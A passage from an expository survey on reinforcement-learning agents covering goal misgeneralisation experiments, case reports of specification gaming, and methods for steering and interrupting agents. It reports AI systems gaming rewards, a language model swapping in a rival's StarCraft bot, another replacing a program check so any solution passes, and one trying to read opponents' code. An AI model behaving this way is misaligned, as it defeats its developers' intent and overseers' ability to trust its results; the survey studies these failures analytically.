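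| Game | Distinguishing levels needed with random sampling | Result of choosing levels by regret |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese usually in the corner | About 10% | Every version worked at 1%, and some at lower shares |
| Cheese usually on a dish | About 1% | Worked at lower shares |
| Keys and chests | About 10% | Worked at lower shares with exact regret, but ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than random sampling |

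With exact regret, ACCEL performed well in all three games even at the lowest share, so the method's main weakness is how it estimates regret. In a level with many keys and few chests, the agent rarely achieves a high return by chance, so its best return to date is far below the maximum possible. The estimated regret is then too low, and the adversary doesn't select the levels that would correct the agent.

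The adversary can also choose only levels that it can produce. When the mixture contained no distinguishing levels, the method worked only if ACCEL's changes could create them, for instance by moving the cheese. The designers don't have to know which unintended goal the agent might learn, but they need a level generator flexible enough to expose it. They also need the reward to be correct on unusual levels, which may be hard to ensure outside a simple game.

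### Preferences between 276 pairs of objects

Moving a coin tests one pair of goals. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) measured how agents choose between many different objects, and asked whether those choices could be predicted from the agents' training.

Each agent learned with PPO to reach one kind of object, such as a red cross, in random 8-by-8 mazes. The 12 objects combined three colours with four shapes. The researchers trained one agent on each object, then trained copies of every agent on a second object, which was always red or black. This gave 12 agents with one stage of training and 96 with two, or 108 in total. For a second analysis, they added 190 agents that had trained with a worthless distractor in the maze, for a total of 298.

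The tests put two objects in a maze and recorded which one the agent reached first. With one new colour and two new shapes, there were 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each agent played 100 games with every pair.

The agents mostly chose consistently, although nothing in training required them to. Brown and Young used three quarters of each agent's pairs to give every object an Elo score for that agent, then used the scores to predict the agent's choices in the remaining pairs. Excluding near ties, the predictions were right for 89.7% of pairs. An agent that preferred A to B and B to C therefore usually preferred A to C. This tests consistency because the scores came from the same agent's other choices and not from its training history.

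Agents trained in two stages kept their preference for the features of their first goal, even though the second stage never rewarded those features. For example, an agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still strongly favoured blue objects and diamonds. An existing preference could also block a new one. An agent trained on a red diamond could find a red cross just by going for red. After training on the red cross too, it favoured red even more, but had a much weaker preference for crosses than an agent trained only on the red cross.

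### Predicting a preference from the training history

Brown and Young's model for predicting these preferences is called *latent policy gradients*. It describes each agent with ten hidden numbers instead of the network's 4.8 million weights, and simulates how training changes them. The hidden numbers determine a value v for every object. An agent facing objects a and b reaches a with probability

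e^v(a) / ( e^v(a) + e^v(b) + 1 )

where the 1 stands for reaching neither. Training on a goal raises its value by gradient ascent, until a bonus for randomness balances the gain. With the settings that best fit the data, this happens at a value of 1.43.

Training on a goal g also changes the value of every other object b, depending on how similar the network finds the two:

change in v(b) = change in v(g) × K(b, g) / K(g, g)

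K measures similarity and is fitted to the agents' choices. For the blue diamond and the red cross, K is 8.84 for the diamond with itself, 12.57 for the cross with itself and −1.04 for the diamond with the cross. Before training, both values are below zero.

| | Before training | After the blue diamond | After the red cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the blue diamond | −1.57 | 1.43 | 1.17 |
| Value of the red cross | −1.38 | −1.74 | 1.43 |

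In the second stage, the value of the cross rises by 3.17. The diamond's value changes by 3.17 × (−1.04) / 12.57, or −0.26, so it stays high. When this agent meets both objects, the formula predicts that it will reach the cross in 50% of games, the diamond in 38% and neither in 12%. For an agent trained only on the red cross, the corresponding predictions are 78%, 3% and 19%.

The calculation suggests why old goals persist. The blue diamond never appears in the second stage, so the agent has no chance to learn to avoid it. The diamond's value can change only through its similarity to the cross, and the two have almost nothing in common.

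The full model predicted the preferred object correctly in 87.7% of cases, again excluding near ties. The figure drops to 79.0% without the games in which the agent reached neither object. These results come from the data used to fit the model, but the model did almost as well on agents held out of the fit. It also predicted the choices of two-stage agents much better than chance when fitted only to one-stage agents.

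A version that used only the last stage of training was right in only 77.3% of cases, which is good evidence that earlier training matters. A version that used both stages but ignored their order was right in 87.1%. Brown and Young found that order matters when the two goals share a feature, but order explains little of the overall pattern.

### Preferences or visual shortcuts

Brown and Young write about what their agents "value". A more modest reading is that the network has learned to steer towards certain colours and shapes, some more strongly than others. The agents' consistent choices fit both readings, because an agent drawn to each feature with a fixed strength would always go to the object that attracted it more, and so would choose as consistently as someone with settled tastes.

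Several results support the shortcut interpretation. Langosco and colleagues' maze agent followed colour over shape, while Brown and Young's agents mostly followed shape over colour. Both teams used convolutional networks and PPO, so the difference probably comes from details such as how the objects were drawn and how the networks were built. In Brown and Young's mazes, black was the weakest feature, and the walls were also black. In the game with cheese on a dish, Abdel Sadek and colleagues encouraged the agent to follow the dish by including it six times in the input and the cheese only once. In each case, what the agent pursued seems to have depended partly on what was easiest to see.

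But an agent that navigates an unfamiliar maze to the wrong corner is doing more than moving towards a colour. The appearance of objects also cannot fully explain which goal an agent learns. In another of Shah and colleagues' games, agents collect apples for reward and shields for protection against monsters. Agents trained on games of 25 steps, when monsters were nearly always around, kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, while agents trained on games of 100 steps mostly stopped, even though the shields looked the same to both.

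Part of the dispute is about definitions. Shah and colleagues say that an agent has a goal if its behaviour can be viewed as performing some task well, even if the network doesn't represent that goal. By this definition, an agent that steers towards crosses has a goal, even if it relies on a shortcut to do so. Ngo and colleagues are concerned with goals that the network represents internally, which none of these behavioural tests can establish.

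Langosco and colleagues tried to measure this distinction by testing whether an agent's path is better explained as an attempt to reach some square or as the output of a "device", a fixed table of reactions. The test gave a probability above 99.9% that a path to the goal's old location was goal-directed, but only 7% for a path that wandered at random until it met a memorised route. However, these paths were generated by rule, not by trained networks. The device could also react only to the square in front of it, whereas a network sees the whole maze, so the test does not rule out a more sophisticated shortcut.

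Better evidence would come from situations where the two readings predict different behaviour. Researchers could make an attractive object useless or harmful and see whether the agent learns to leave it alone. The agent with the misleading partner failed such a test, which shows that it was not pursuing reward, though it may still have had the goal of following. Brown and Young's agents could not be tested this way, because their networks have no memory of what happened earlier in the game. Researchers could also put the preferred object behind a long wall, so that the agent has to move away from it first. An agent that is simply pulled towards the object would get stuck at the wall, while one that treats the object as a destination should go round.

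Researchers can also look inside the agent. If they find where a network stores its destination, they can change that destination and see whether the agent plans a new route. Experiments that edit a maze agent attempt this. Some policies, unlike networks with millions of weights, are simple enough to read directly. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) includes a case study of an agent whose policy is a decision tree, trained in a game where the target and the lava never moved. The tree was good enough for that one layout, but its rules showed that the agent had not learned to find the target in general.

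### How far small mazes can be trusted

Small mazes let researchers train hundreds of agents and change one feature at a time, which would take far too much computation with an agent like AlphaStar. They also make the problem unusually simple. Each object in Brown and Young's mazes has only a colour and a shape, and their model adds a value for the colour to a value for the shape. A goal such as keeping an army safe while gathering resources may not break down into parts like this. Brown and Young also used only one network design and one learning algorithm, trained each agent once, and never went beyond two stages.

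These experiments are also poor evidence of how often goal misgeneralisation occurs, because the researchers usually built the games around an unintended goal they had already thought of. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that many of their own examples have this limitation. They propose varying features that stay fixed in training and counting how many of them change the agent's goal.

None of these studies tested an agent trained by self-play or one that plays at the level of the best humans. A more capable network might learn the intended goal more reliably, or it might learn unintended goals that are harder to notice.

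## Case reports of agents exploiting their reward or their rules

The agents that ran past the moved coin had a correct reward but learned the wrong goal from it. In *specification gaming*, also called reward hacking, the reward or the rules are flawed, and the agent scores well by them in a way their designer did not intend.

An agent that runs past the coin misses its reward, so checking the reward reveals the problem. But an agent that games its specification earns a high reward, so people notice the problem only if they watch what it does. Further training on a faulty reward usually makes the agent better at exploiting it.

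Most of the evidence consists of case reports, in which developers describe something surprising that one of their agents did.

### A boat race scored by targets

In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, players score points by hitting targets along the course, not by making progress around it. OpenAI used this score as the agent's reward because it assumed that a high score would reflect a good race (*Faulty reward functions*). The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets repeatedly. It never finished the race, but it outscored human players by 20%, according to Net Literacy's *From OpenAI Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2020), a summary of OpenAI's post. The human players were presumably trying to win the race, so their lower scores don't show that the agent was the better player.

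Suppose a full race takes 100 seconds and passes 20 targets worth one point each, while a loop in the lagoon takes 10 seconds and hits three. Circling for 100 seconds would earn 30 points, 10 more than racing. A bonus of more than 10 points for finishing would make racing the better choice. But if the agent had 1,000 seconds, circling would earn 300 points, and the bonus would have to be far larger.

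DeepMind (2020) treats the points for targets as a shaping reward, like the extra rewards in OpenAI's Dota 2 training, and notes that such rewards can change which policy is best unless they are *potential-based*. A potential-based reward for moving from state s to state s′ has the form

F = γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

The potential Φ is a number that the designer assigns to each state, such as the share of the course completed. If γ is 1, a boat that goes from 30% of the course to 40% gains 0.1, and loses 0.1 when it drifts back. A full circle therefore earns nothing. With discounting, the rewards over T steps add up to

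γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

because all the terms in between cancel. The first term shrinks towards zero over a long run, and the second depends only on the starting position. The shaping therefore adds the same amount to every policy's return and cannot make circling better than racing. The designer still needs a correct main reward for finishing, and a measure of progress that the agent cannot fake.

A different remedy limits how far the agent can move away from normal behaviour. *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* (Laidlaw, 2025) defines reward hacking in terms of a *proxy reward*, a measurable substitute for the true objective. Reward hacking occurs when the proxy works within a certain range of behaviour, but pursuing it leads the agent outside that range and makes it worse at the true objective. Among boats that race normally, those that hit more targets may well get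 further along the course, but that connection breaks down in the lagoon.

Laidlaw's method balances the proxy reward against staying close to a reference behaviour, and it did better than earlier methods in realistic test tasks. AlphaStar's penalty for departing from human play had a similar form, although DeepMind used it to help the agent explore. Such a penalty can also rule out good strategies. An Atari agent held close to ordinary play might never have learned to tunnel through the wall in Breakout, a strategy that was as unexpected as circling in the lagoon but served the aim of the game.

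### The Q\*bert bug

In the Atari game Q\*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes to change their colour. *Back to Basics* (2018) describes an agent that exploited a bug in the game. After finishing the first level, it jumped about seemingly at random. The game did not move on to the next level, the cubes began to blink, and the score rose sharply.

The agent was trained with an *evolution strategy* rather than reinforcement learning. This method makes many copies of a network with small random changes to the weights, lets each copy play, and combines the best 50 into the starting point for the next round. It uses only the total score of each game, without estimating which actions were good. The case shows that replacing the learning algorithm does not remove the problem if the score stays the same.

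The table gives average scores after five hours of training, with each method's three runs in order of score. The second method is another evolution strategy, developed at OpenAI.

| Run | Strategy that found the bug | OpenAI's strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 263,242 | 12,775 |
| Middle | 16,673 | 5,075 |
| Worst | 5,137 | 4,300 |

The best run's network averaged 263,242 points over 30 test games with slightly different starting conditions, but 22 of those games ended with a low score. The other eight must have averaged close to a million points, about 50 times the human expert's 18,900 in DeepMind's 2013 comparison. The overall average makes the agent look superhuman, even though its median score was low.

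Fixing the bug would stop this exploit. No new reward would be needed, unlike in CoastRunners, because the points in Q\*bert reflect what the game's designers wanted as long as the program works properly.

### Physics exploits in hide-and-seek

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, trained teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable boxes and ramps. At each time step, the hiders received +1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers received the opposite. Agents could also lock objects in place so that the other team could not move them. The seekers could not move for the first 40% of each game, which gave the hiders time to prepare.

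Both teams learned by self-play with PPO, and each new strategy pushed the other team to adapt. After about 25 million games, the hiders built shelters out of boxes. About 75 million games later, the seekers used ramps to climb in, and the hiders soon learned to drag the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them there. The researchers expected no further strategies.

By 380 million games, however, the seekers had learned to "surf". A seeker moved a box next to a locked ramp, climbed the ramp onto the box, and rode it to the shelter. This worked because the simulator let agents move themselves even when they were not touching the ground, and if an agent held on to the box beneath it, the box moved too.

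The surfing seekers exploited an unintended feature of the physics rather than a flaw in the reward, since they did find the hiders. The hiders eventually responded by locking every box before building their shelter, so self-play partly fixed the problem without any change to the simulator. The hiders' reward still continued to fall, probably because teams of one or two often ran out of time to lock everything. Self-play also cannot be relied on to correct an exploit that helps both sides or that the opponent cannot prevent.

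Other exploits needed a rule to stop them. Some hiders fled the play area, using boxes as shields. The environment includes a penalty of −10 for going too far outside. Staying hidden rather than being seen is worth at most 2 points per time step, so the penalty would easily outweigh the benefit if it were applied at every step outside.

In a variant of the game, the seekers collected food and the hiders lost reward for every piece taken. Baker and colleagues hoped the hiders would build a large fort around the food. Instead, the hiders pushed the motionless seekers into a corner during the preparation phase and walled them in with boxes. A penalty already kept the hiders away from the outer walls after the preparation phase. When the team extended it to the whole game, the hiders needed twice as much training but still learned to trap the seekers, by staying near the centre and using a long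 box to push them into the corner.

Hide-and-seek also provides some evidence on when exploits appear. Baker and colleagues trained agents in seven versions of the environment with different amounts of randomisation. Surfing emerged in all three versions with randomly placed walls and in none of the four without walls. The simpler versions, without walls, also produced fewer of the legitimate strategies.

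### Language models that write game-playing programs

The agents in these three cases had no instructions to misunderstand. Agents based on language models do receive instructions in words, which give them more information about what their developers want. Many can also write and run programs and download files, which gives them more ways to reach a high score.

In *LLM Skirmish*, language models compete in a real-time strategy game by writing the code that controls their units. In a post on HN Showcase, the project's developer estimates that about a third of its code went into securing the test environment, because GPT 5.2 kept trying to read its opponents' strategies in advance. The developer responded by blocking access to the files. The post gives no count of the attempts.

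A better-documented case comes from StarSkirmish, a competition in which language models write bots that play StarCraft: Brood War. On 2 October 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was losing to other bots. It then downloaded Stardust, a leading bot that the programmer Bruce Mackenzie Nielsen created in 2020, and ran it in place of its own. The organiser, Kai McPheeters, restored Astra's earlier code and let the model continue (Kotzer, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Gets Frustrated Losing At StarCraft And Decides To Cheat*).

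Stardust would have been a large improvement. In a separate StarSkirmish test, Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the best bots of any language model, but Stardust still ranked above them.

Reports differ on how Astra did afterwards. According to Kotzer, McPheeters said a few hours later that the model could now beat top-tier bots. Slashdot's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Gets Frustrated Losing At StarCraft And Decides To Cheat* (2026) reports that two days after the swap, McPheeters asked online whether Astra could avoid going "0 — 1000" and answered no. The opponent in that series is unclear, so both statements may be true.

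### What the StarCraft rules allowed

*GPT-6 Astra поймали на читерстве в StarCraft* (Antipov, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the rules. In the mode it describes, each model writes a bot in C++ and must get past five levels of opponents. The model can practise against reference bots without limit but may not read its opponents' source code. Stardust is one of the opponents on the top level.

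Kotzer gives a time limit of one hour, whereas Antipov says that limit applies to the separate test and this mode has none. Antipov's version fits better with *GPT-6 Astra d'OpenAI, frustré de perdre à StarCraft, décide de tricher*, which says Astra was at the second-hardest level when it made the swap. If Antipov is right, time pressure does not explain the swap, because the model could have kept working on its own bot.

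McPheeters called the swap cheating. *GPT-6 Astra Tried to Replace Its StarCraft Bot With a Human-Written Rival* (Kicevski, 2026) describes the task as building a bot, not importing one. The swap clearly defeated the purpose of the competition, but it is less clear that it broke an explicit rule. The only specific ban that Antipov reports is on reading opponents' code, and a program can download and run a bot without reading its code.

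Ambiguous instructions could explain the behaviour. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Tried to Win at StarCraft* (2026) reports a debate over whether Astra was cheating or solving a problem. Programmers often reuse one another's work, and *Stardust* itself uses an existing library to analyse terrain and a modified version of another program to simulate combat. If Astra interpreted its task as "enter the strongest bot you can", choosing a free, published bot could have been sensible.

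One reply is that the context made the intention fairly obvious. A ban on reading opponents' code makes little sense if a competitor may submit an opponent's entire program. At the top level, Astra's entry would have played a copy of itself. Stardust's licence also bars people from entering modified copies, known as forks, in StarCraft AI competitions without the author's written consent. The author added this condition after nearly identical copies of an earlier bot flooded tournaments in 2018. So people had already exploited the same loophole, and the community had objected.

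A second reply is that ambiguity doesn't make the behaviour harmless. People rarely list every forbidden shortcut, so an agent that takes any shortcut left open is hard to control even if it never breaks a written rule. Ambiguity also doesn't explain every case. Antipov recalls that in 2025 METR, which evaluates AI models, reported that OpenAI's o3 had replaced the check on its programs so that any solution would pass. It is hard to think of a reasonable reading of a programming task that would permit this.

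Ambiguous instructions are a plausible explanation for the StarCraft case, but this is untested. Organisers could run the competition many times with two sets of instructions, one asking for a strong bot and the other explicitly forbidding the use of other people's bots. If the swaps stopped under the second set, ambiguity would be the likely cause. Thirty runs without a swap would put the swap rate below about 10%, with 95% confidence.

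### From one incident to a rate

A reliable case report proves that a behaviour can occur but gives little evidence of how often it does, because people publish surprising results and ignore ordinary ones. Suppose a model swaps in someone else's program in one out of 1,000 runs. Over 1,000 runs, there is a 63% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of at least one swap. A run with a swap would be reported, and the report could be identical to one about a model that makes the swap half the time.

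The Q\*bert study comes closer to giving a rate, because the researchers also reported the failures. The agent got high scores in eight of 30 games, which gives a 95% interval of 12% to 46%. This applies to only one trained network, and the other two runs show no sign of the bug in their average scores. In *Emergent tool use*, a post on hide-and-seek, OpenAI's experienced developers give useful but unquantified testimony that agents "quite often" find unintended ways to exploit an environment.

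Case reports are even weaker evidence of causes. Several headlines attributed Astra's swap to frustration, and Rod Breslau, who was watching the games, also described it that way in a post. The sequence of events shows only that the swap followed a series of losses. Astra might have done the same after a series of wins, or its training might have rewarded passing tests by any available means. Repeating the competition against weaker opponents would show whether losing matters. Comparing the model before and after reinforcement learning would show whether that training made such swaps more common.

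## Experiments in steering and interrupting agents

When a written reward teaches an agent the wrong behaviour, people can try to direct it in other ways. During training, they can replace the score with their own judgements or add penalties for unwanted behaviour. During play, they can keep its moves close to those of human players, give it instructions in words, edit the activations in its network or interrupt it. AlphaStar's strategy summary z and its action-rate limit were also controls of this kind. A control that works in familiar situations may fail in new ones or against a determined opponent, and it may make the agent play worse.

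### Human comparisons in place of a score

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents on the seven Atari games from DeepMind's 2013 paper without giving them the score. Three processes ran at the same time:

1. The agent played, and a policy-gradient method adjusted it to earn more predicted reward.
2. A program picked pairs of video clips from the agent's play, each one to two seconds long, and a person chose the better clip.
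3. A second network, the *reward model*, learned to predict rewards that fitted the person's choices.

The reward model gives the probability that a person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 as

P = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

where R₁ and R₂ are the predicted rewards added up over each clip. If R₁ is 2 and R₂ is 1, P is 73%. If the person then chooses clip 2, training lowers the predicted rewards in clip 1 and raises those in clip 2. Elo ratings work in much the same way, with players in place of clips. Because people make mistakes even in easy cases, the team also assumed that 10% of answers were random.

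Each agent trained with human feedback received 5,500 comparisons, which took people about five hours to make. People judged less than 1% of what the agents did. For comparison, the team trained other agents on simulated answers, which always favoured the clip with the higher real score.

| Game | Result compared with training on the real score |
|---|---|
| Beam Rider, Pong | Simulated answers matched it or came close, even with 3,300 comparisons |
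| Seaquest | Simulated answers came close, but learning was slower |
| Q\*bert | Simulated answers came close, but the agent trained by people never got past the first level |
| Space Invaders, Breakout | Simulated answers brought large improvements but never matched it |
| Enduro | People's answers gave a better result than the real score |

In most games, human answers worked about as well as simulated ones or slightly worse. In the racing game Enduro, an agent exploring at random rarely overtakes another car, so the real score gives it little to learn from. People rewarded any progress towards overtaking, which worked like a shaped reward. The Q\*bert failure may have come from clips that were too short to judge. Each result with human answers comes from a single training run, so the differences between games are uncertain.

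The method also let people choose a goal that no score measured. After about 1,300 comparisons, an Enduro agent learned to drive level with other cars instead of passing them. Its driving faltered when the background changed, so this control was unreliable even within one game.

Training can exploit errors in the reward model even without a human opponent, because it reinforces whatever behaviour the model overrates. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, some Pong agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies. Collecting comparisons throughout training helped, because people could correct the model as the agent's behaviour changed.

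The survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) describes a later version in which Ibarz and colleagues added recordings of human play and assumed that people always prefer these to the agent's own clips. That assumption is sensible while the agent is a beginner, but it would hold back an agent that had become better than the people it learned from.

### Penalties for unfair driving

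Comparing clips is useful when people can recognise a goal but cannot write it down. Racing etiquette was similarly hard to specify for Gran Turismo Sophy, Sony's racing agent. Stewards penalise drivers for causing collisions, but the rules are ambiguous and their decisions depend on context. The game records contact between cars but not which driver was at fault.

Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*, rewarded their racing agent, Sophy, for progress along the track and for gaining ground on nearby cars. They first tried to write penalties that assigned blame for each collision, but stewards and test drivers found the agents more aggressive as the blame was assigned more precisely. The team therefore penalised Sophy for every collision, whoever caused it. They also added a penalty for hitting a car from behind,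 which grew with the square of the difference in speed.

Raising the general collision penalty made Sophy very timid on Sarthe, the fastest track, so the team instead added a penalty for particular kinds of collision, such as sideswiping a car on a straight. When they removed parts of the collision penalties in an ablation, Sophy became much more aggressive, and the test drivers and stewards judged the agents far too unsportsmanlike.

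Sophy needed suitable training opponents as well as the right penalties. Human drivers sometimes brake a fraction of a second earlier than Sophy would, and an agent that has raced only against copies of itself may collide with them. The team therefore trained Sophy against a mixture of earlier agents and the game's built-in drivers. Sophy became too aggressive when it trained only against the built-in drivers, and less competitive when it trained against an aggressive opponent.

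In July 2021, four copies of Sophy lost a team event to four of the world's best Gran Turismo players by 86 points to 70. Sophy won the rematch in October by 104 to 52. In the rematch's race at Sarthe, Sophy received two penalties for excessive contact, while the human team received one penalty and two warnings. Because the opponents were skilled people trying to win, these races are better evidence of how fairly the agent drives than races against copies of itself would be. But the tracks were familiar, and three penalties are too few to show which side drove more fairly.

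The October score shows that Sophy could follow the rules fairly well and still beat top players. It does not show how much the penalties reduced its performance, because the team had also enlarged the network and improved the training since July. Sophy gave up some competitiveness at the crowded start in Sarthe, where the team wanted an agent that test drivers would accept and that did not lose too many places. The team used one policy for the first 2,100 metres and a more competitive one after that. The reward was only one of the team's means of controlling Sophy, because a committee also chose the final policies from many saved versions, partly by watching videos and asking test drivers.

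### Search anchored to human play

Sophy's racing etiquette was fixed once its training ended, whereas a search that stays close to human play has a setting that people can change between games without retraining the network.

*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) used networks that imitated human chess and Go players to guide the same kind of tree search as AlphaZero's. The constant c in the search formula sets how much weight the search gives to the moves people usually play relative to its own evaluations, with a larger c favouring the human moves. The table shows how often the program's preferred move matched the human player's.

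| Human players | Network alone | c = 10 | c = 5 | c = 2 | c = 1 | c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess players rated 1900–1999 | 53.2% | 53.6% | 54.0% | 54.3% | 53.8% | 52.4% |
| Go professionals | 57.8% | 58.1% | 58.3% | 58.5% | 58.1% | 57.1% |

A moderate amount of search made the program better at predicting people's moves, probably because strong players look ahead too. It also made the program stronger, and with suitable settings the program won more than 85% of its games against the network alone. In these tests, human-like play and strength increased together, up to a point. However, the network alone was a weak opponent, and the team did not test the program against people. The results don't show how much strength an AlphaZero-level program would lose by staying close to human moves.

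For Diplomacy, a board game for seven players who all move at once, the team wrote the trade-off directly into the agent's objective:

average value of π − λ KL(π, τ)

Here π is the agent's policy, τ (tau) is the policy that imitates people, and KL measures the difference between them. If the values of the moves stay fixed, the best policy gives each move a probability proportional to

human probability × exp( value / λ )

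Suppose people choose move A 90% of the time and move B 10% of the time, but A has a value of 0.5 and B a value of 0.7. With λ = 0.1, the weight of A is 0.9 × e⁵ = 133.6 and the weight of B is 0.1 × e⁷ = 109.7. Dividing each weight by their sum gives 55% for A and 45% for B.

| λ | Move A | Move B | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 12% | 0.52 |
| 0.1 | 55% | 45% | 0.59 |
| 0.05 | 14% | 86% | 0.67 |
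| 0.01 | almost 0% | almost 100% | 0.70 |

Halving λ from 0.1 to 0.05 shifts the agent from slightly preferring the usual human move to mostly playing the better one. The last column shows how many points the agent loses on average by playing like a human in this position, which is 0.11 at λ = 0.1.

In Diplomacy, each player's best move depends on what the others do, so the algorithm repeats the calculation many times and averages the results. Jacob and colleagues tested it in a version of the game without negotiation. With λ = 0.1, the agent predicted human moves about as well as pure imitation and scored 1.4 times as much. With λ = 0.001, it scored about 5% more than a search without the anchor and predicted human moves about 6% better.

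A slight pull towards human play therefore did not weaken the agent here and may have helped it. One likely reason is that the search also used the human policy to predict the other six players. When each seat went to a random member of a pool of eight agents, the anchored agent averaged 32.9% of the points, compared with 31.3% for the best agent without an anchor. The difference is less than two standard errors, so it could be due to chance. The pool tested the agent with unfamiliar partners and rivals, but none had trained to exploit it. An opponent who knew which human mistakes the agent still makes might do much better.

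Meta later used a version of this anchored search in Cicero, an agent for the full game of Diplomacy, in which players negotiate in writing. The search chose Cicero's moves, and a language model wrote messages that fitted the plan. Meta's 2022 paper in *Science* reports that, over 40 games in an anonymous online league, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and finished in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game.

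Cicero's results in the league games are good evidence that an agent anchored to human play can succeed with people it has never met. The games did not include a version of Cicero without the anchor, so they do not show how much the anchor contributed. The other players, like AlphaStar's opponents on Battle.net, had little opportunity to recognise the agent and look for its weaknesses.

### Instructions in unfamiliar games

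A setting such as λ changes the agent's general style, while instructions in words let a user request something specific. XLand's agents could also be given specific goals, but only in a formal language.

*SIMA 2* (2025) describes a DeepMind agent, built on Google's Gemini language model, that plays 3D video games using the same screen images and keyboard and mouse controls as people. DeepMind trained it mainly on recordings of people following instructions, then used reinforcement learning on tasks whose completion a program could check. Some of the rewards were for following instructions more closely.

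SIMA 2 was trained on seven commercial games and three research environments. DeepMind then tested it in two games it had not trained on, Minecraft and the Viking survival game ASKA. In both, its success rate was more than 10 percentage points higher than its predecessor's. In Minecraft it completed tasks in 26 of 50 categories, compared with two for the earlier agent. Each category had 15 different starting conditions and the agent did not need to succeed in all of them, so this result is not a success rate of 52%.

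For comparison, DeepMind recruited people who had played other video games but not these. On their first attempts, these players completed about 32% of selected ASKA tasks and 19% of selected Minecraft tasks. DeepMind concludes that the agent is approaching the level of a human newcomer, but warns against reading too much into the comparison. People often ran out of time, while the agent more often failed because it explored badly. Minecraft was also less new to the agent than to these players, since Gemini had learned about the game from text and images. ASKA is a better test because it only came out in 2024.

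The agent could also follow instructions in forms that were not in its gameplay training, such as French, emojis and a sketch of a tree. In another unfamiliar game, The Gunk, a person guided it step by step through the first 15 to 20 minutes. DeepMind does not give a success rate for these examples.

DeepMind also tested whether the agent stopped when it had finished. In some tasks, the agent failed if it took too many actions after completing the instruction. This is a useful test of control because an agent that keeps going may undo its work or start something nobody asked for.

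It is hard to say how much playing strength SIMA 2 loses by following instructions, because there was no equally trained agent that ignored them. Without the gameplay training, the Gemini model that SIMA 2 started from completed only 3.2% of the tasks in the training games. The training lowered Gemini's score by 8% on a coding test, 15% on a mathematics test and 20% on a science test. DeepMind calls these reductions modest, but they could matter for instructions that require careful reasoning.

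In these experiments, the agent fought zombies and spiders but never a skilled opponent, and combat was one of its weaker skills. Nobody gave it misleading instructions or tried to turn it against the person directing it.

SIMA 2 could also practise in ASKA without human help. Gemini suggested tasks and rated videos of the agent's attempts from 0 to 100. The ratings eventually rose above 50, the threshold for success, on every task in a fixed set. Because the agent was trained on these ratings, some of the improvement may come from learning what Gemini rates highly rather than from getting better at the tasks. The endless Pong rallies show that an agent can score well on a learned reward function without doing what people want.

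### Editing a maze agent's network

People can also steer an agent by changing the numbers inside its network instead of its inputs. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) did this in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, using one of Langosco and colleagues' maze agents. The agent often headed for the top-right corner instead of the cheese, a case of goal misgeneralisation.

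In about 5,000 mazes where the agent had to choose between the cheese and the corner, it reached the cheese 71% of the time. It was more likely to do so when the cheese was close. A formula using three distances in the maze predicted its choice with 82% accuracy.

A layer halfway through the network holds 32,768 activations, arranged as 128 grids of 16 by 16. The researchers looked through these grids and found 11 in which the highest values marked the position of the cheese. To test whether the agent used this information, they replaced the values in these 11 grids with those from another maze. Across 200 mazes, this changed the agent's most likely move at the point of choice in 40% of mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The grids therefore influence what the agent does, although the 11% shows that they also carry other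 information.

The team then removed the cheese and set a single activation in one grid to a high value. The agent often walked to the corresponding part of the maze. To measure this, the team calculated the geometric mean of the probabilities of each correct step on the direct route to a target. Averaged over all possible targets in 13-by-13 mazes, this measure was 0.647 when they edited one grid and 0.695 when they edited all 11.

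These figures are per-step probabilities, not success rates. If the agent had a 0.647 probability of taking each correct step on a ten-step route, it would follow the whole route without a mistake only 1.3% of the time (0.647¹⁰). At 0.695 per step, this rises to 2.6%. The agent could still arrive after a detour, but the control was far from complete.

Moving the cheese itself to the target worked better than any of the edits, so the network must also track the cheese in other ways. Targets far from the route to the top-right corner were the hardest to reach, so the agent's tendency to head for that corner limited where people could send it.

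Mini and colleagues also tried adding and subtracting whole patterns of activations. They recorded the network's activations with and without cheese in a maze, and called the difference the *cheese vector*. Subtracting it made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. A similar vector for the top-right corner worked when they added it but not when they subtracted it, so an edit that works in one direction may not work in the other.

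These results bear on whether such an agent pursues a destination or only reacts to what it observes. The edited agent found its way along corridors to places that contained nothing, which simple attraction to a colour would not fully explain. But the edit may change the cheese location that the network represents without changing what the agent pursues. Subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect as hiding the cheese.

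The tests covered many mazes that the agent had not seen, but only one type of game, with no opponent. The team did not measure how the edits affected the agent's general skill. Such edits can have side effects. For example, an edit that made Leela Chess Zero play more boldly also made it fail some puzzles it had solved before.

### Why Q-learning can ignore interruptions

The simplest way to control an agent is to stop it. This is easy with a trained agent whose network no longer changes, unless it has already learned to avoid being stopped. An agent that is still learning may start to avoid interruptions if they reduce its reward.

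*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) defines an agent as safely interruptible if, despite past interruptions, it learns to act as if nobody will interrupt it again. Such an agent should neither avoid interruptions nor seek them. The paper shows that whether an agent is safely interruptible can depend on a small detail of its learning rule.

The Q-learning target assumes that the agent takes the best next action. A closely related method, *Sarsa*, uses the action a′ that the agent actually takes next, so its target is r + γ Q(s′, a′).

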